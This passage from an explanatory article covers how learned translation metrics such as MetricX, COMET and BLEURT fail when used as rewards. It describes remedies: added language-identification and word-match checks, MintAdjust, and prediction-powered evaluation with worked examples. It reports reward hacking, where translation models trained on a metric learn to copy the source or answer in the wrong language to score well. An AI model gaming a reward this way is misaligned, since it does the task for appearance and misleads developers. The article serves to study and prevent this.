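- BLEURT had a synthetic stage and failed badly, while COMET had none and held up better. The two also differ in their encoders, inputs and ratings, so this doesn't show that the synthetic stage was harmful.
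- InstructScore learned entirely from synthetic errors. When Pombal and colleagues used it to choose among Chinese–English translations, its own score improved from −6.07 to −4.86, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 81.00 and chrF from 49.80 to 47.24.
- MetricX-24 was trained on several kinds of synthetic failure and still overrates others.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give examples of the third problem in *Mending the Holes*. They used MetricX-24 without references as a reward for translation into many languages, some with little training data. For some language pairs, the system learned to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

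In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX gave a Korean translation a penalty of 2.4 out of 25 and an English paraphrase 3.1. A Chinese translation with an invented ending got 2.1. An output containing the whole Chinese translation twice got 2.9, although MetricX's developers had considered synthetic examples of duplication unnecessary. xCOMET gave the Korean translation a score of 97.9 out of 100.

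MetricX's synthetic examples don't include accurate translations into the wrong language. Synthetic training may therefore protect a metric mainly against the failures that its developers thought of, and optimising a system for the metric's score tends to produce other failures.

### Adding the missing failures

One remedy is to find these failures and add them to the training data. The MSLC test collection, which *Remedy-R* (2025) uses to test a metric, includes copied sources, mixed languages and fluent text in the wrong language. Developers could run such tests before using a metric as a reward. Synthetic examples can be very effective against a specific weakness, as they were when MetricX-23 learned to recognise exact copies of the reference. However, that experiment measured only recognition, not whether a translation system trained on the repaired metric would exploit another weakness.

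Liu and colleagues left MetricX unchanged and added two checks to the reward. If a language-identification program finds the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

reward = MetricX + 20 × F1

where MetricX runs from −25 to 0, and F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. Precision is the number of matched word pairs divided by the length of the translation, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the source.

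Suppose a 10-word translation matches 9 of the 10 words in its source. F1 is 0.9, which adds 18 points to the total. If the system appends five invented words, precision falls to 0.6 and F1 to 0.72, so the total falls by 3.6 points even if the MetricX score doesn't change.

In the second check, words copied from the source match perfectly, so the reward could encourage translations that mix two languages. The researchers therefore added another program that detects and removes copied passages before the word matching.

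Training with the full reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.3 to 67.0 across more than 1,400 language directions. The scores came from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge that wasn't part of the reward. The baseline is the model before this training, so the gain reflects the whole method and not just the extra checks.

### Testing with a different metric

Many developers try to avoid interference by testing with a metric they haven't used for tuning. This works poorly if the two metrics make the same mistakes, which is likely when they were trained on similar ratings. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET's and BLEURT's scores for individual translations. COMET also tended to overrate translations chosen with BLEURT, though less than those chosen with COMET.

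They then compared metrics with human ratings of Tower-v2 and its competitors in the 2024 contest. COMET, which had chosen Tower-v2's outputs, reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828 in ranking the systems. MetricX and COMETKiwi reached 0.822, xCOMET 0.820 and chrF only 0.596. Switching to another of these metrics would therefore not have helped.

Their own method, MintAdjust, predicts what COMET's score would have been without the interference. It learns the usual relationship between COMET and several other metrics on translations COMET didn't choose, then applies it to those COMET did. Its accuracy was also 0.828. On comparisons with the strongest competitors, it reached 0.685, against 0.678 for COMET. A different set of input metrics raised overall accuracy to as much as 0.866, but the researchers found that set by trying several on the same test data.

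### Correcting scores with a small human sample

A more reliable remedy is to have people rate some of the texts and use these ratings to measure the metric's error. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this prediction-powered evaluation. To compare systems A and B, they estimate the difference in quality as

difference = H + λ(Mᵤ − Mᵣ)

where H is the average human score difference on the rated texts, Mᵣ is the metric's average difference on the same texts, and Mᵤ is its average difference on the unrated ones. The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets. At λ = 0, only the human ratings count.

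Suppose both systems translate 1,000 texts, and people rate both translations of 100 texts chosen at random. On these 100, people score A 1.0 point higher, while the metric scores it 3.5 points higher. On the other 900, the metric scores A 4.0 points higher. The metric clearly overestimates A's lead, perhaps because A's developers used it as a reward.

The best λ depends on how strongly the metric's differences correlate with the human differences across texts. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the standard deviations are 10 points for the human differences and 12 for the metric's. The formula then gives λ = 0.45, and the estimated difference is 1.0 + 0.45 × (4.0 − 3.5), or about 1.2 points. The table compares this estimate with those from human ratings alone and the metric alone.

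| Method | Estimated lead of A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric only, 1,000 texts | 3.95 | 3.2 to 4.7 |
| People only, 100 texts | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| Both | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 |

The metric alone gives a precise but probably wrong answer. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 148 human comparisons, but it still doesn't show that A is better.

With many unrated texts, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the metric's correlation with human ratings, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. A metric that reverses the human order can also be useful, because λ can be negative. If the metric is uninformative, the best λ is 0 and the only loss is the effort of computing the scores.

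Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT ratings from 2022 to 2024, using 20 to 200 rated texts and 800 unrated ones. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals, though MetricX narrowed them much more.

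The method requires people to rate a random sample of outputs from the current systems, since ratings of earlier versions wouldn't reveal errors that the systems have since learned to exploit. With very few ratings, the standard significance test can also report too many false differences, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences to see what chance alone would produce.

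The paper doesn't test the method specifically on systems trained to exploit a metric. The correction should still work on such systems because it doesn't assume that the metric is accurate. However, the saving would shrink if the metric no longer tracked quality. The correction also can't stop a system from exploiting the metric during training, so developers would need new ratings as the system changes.
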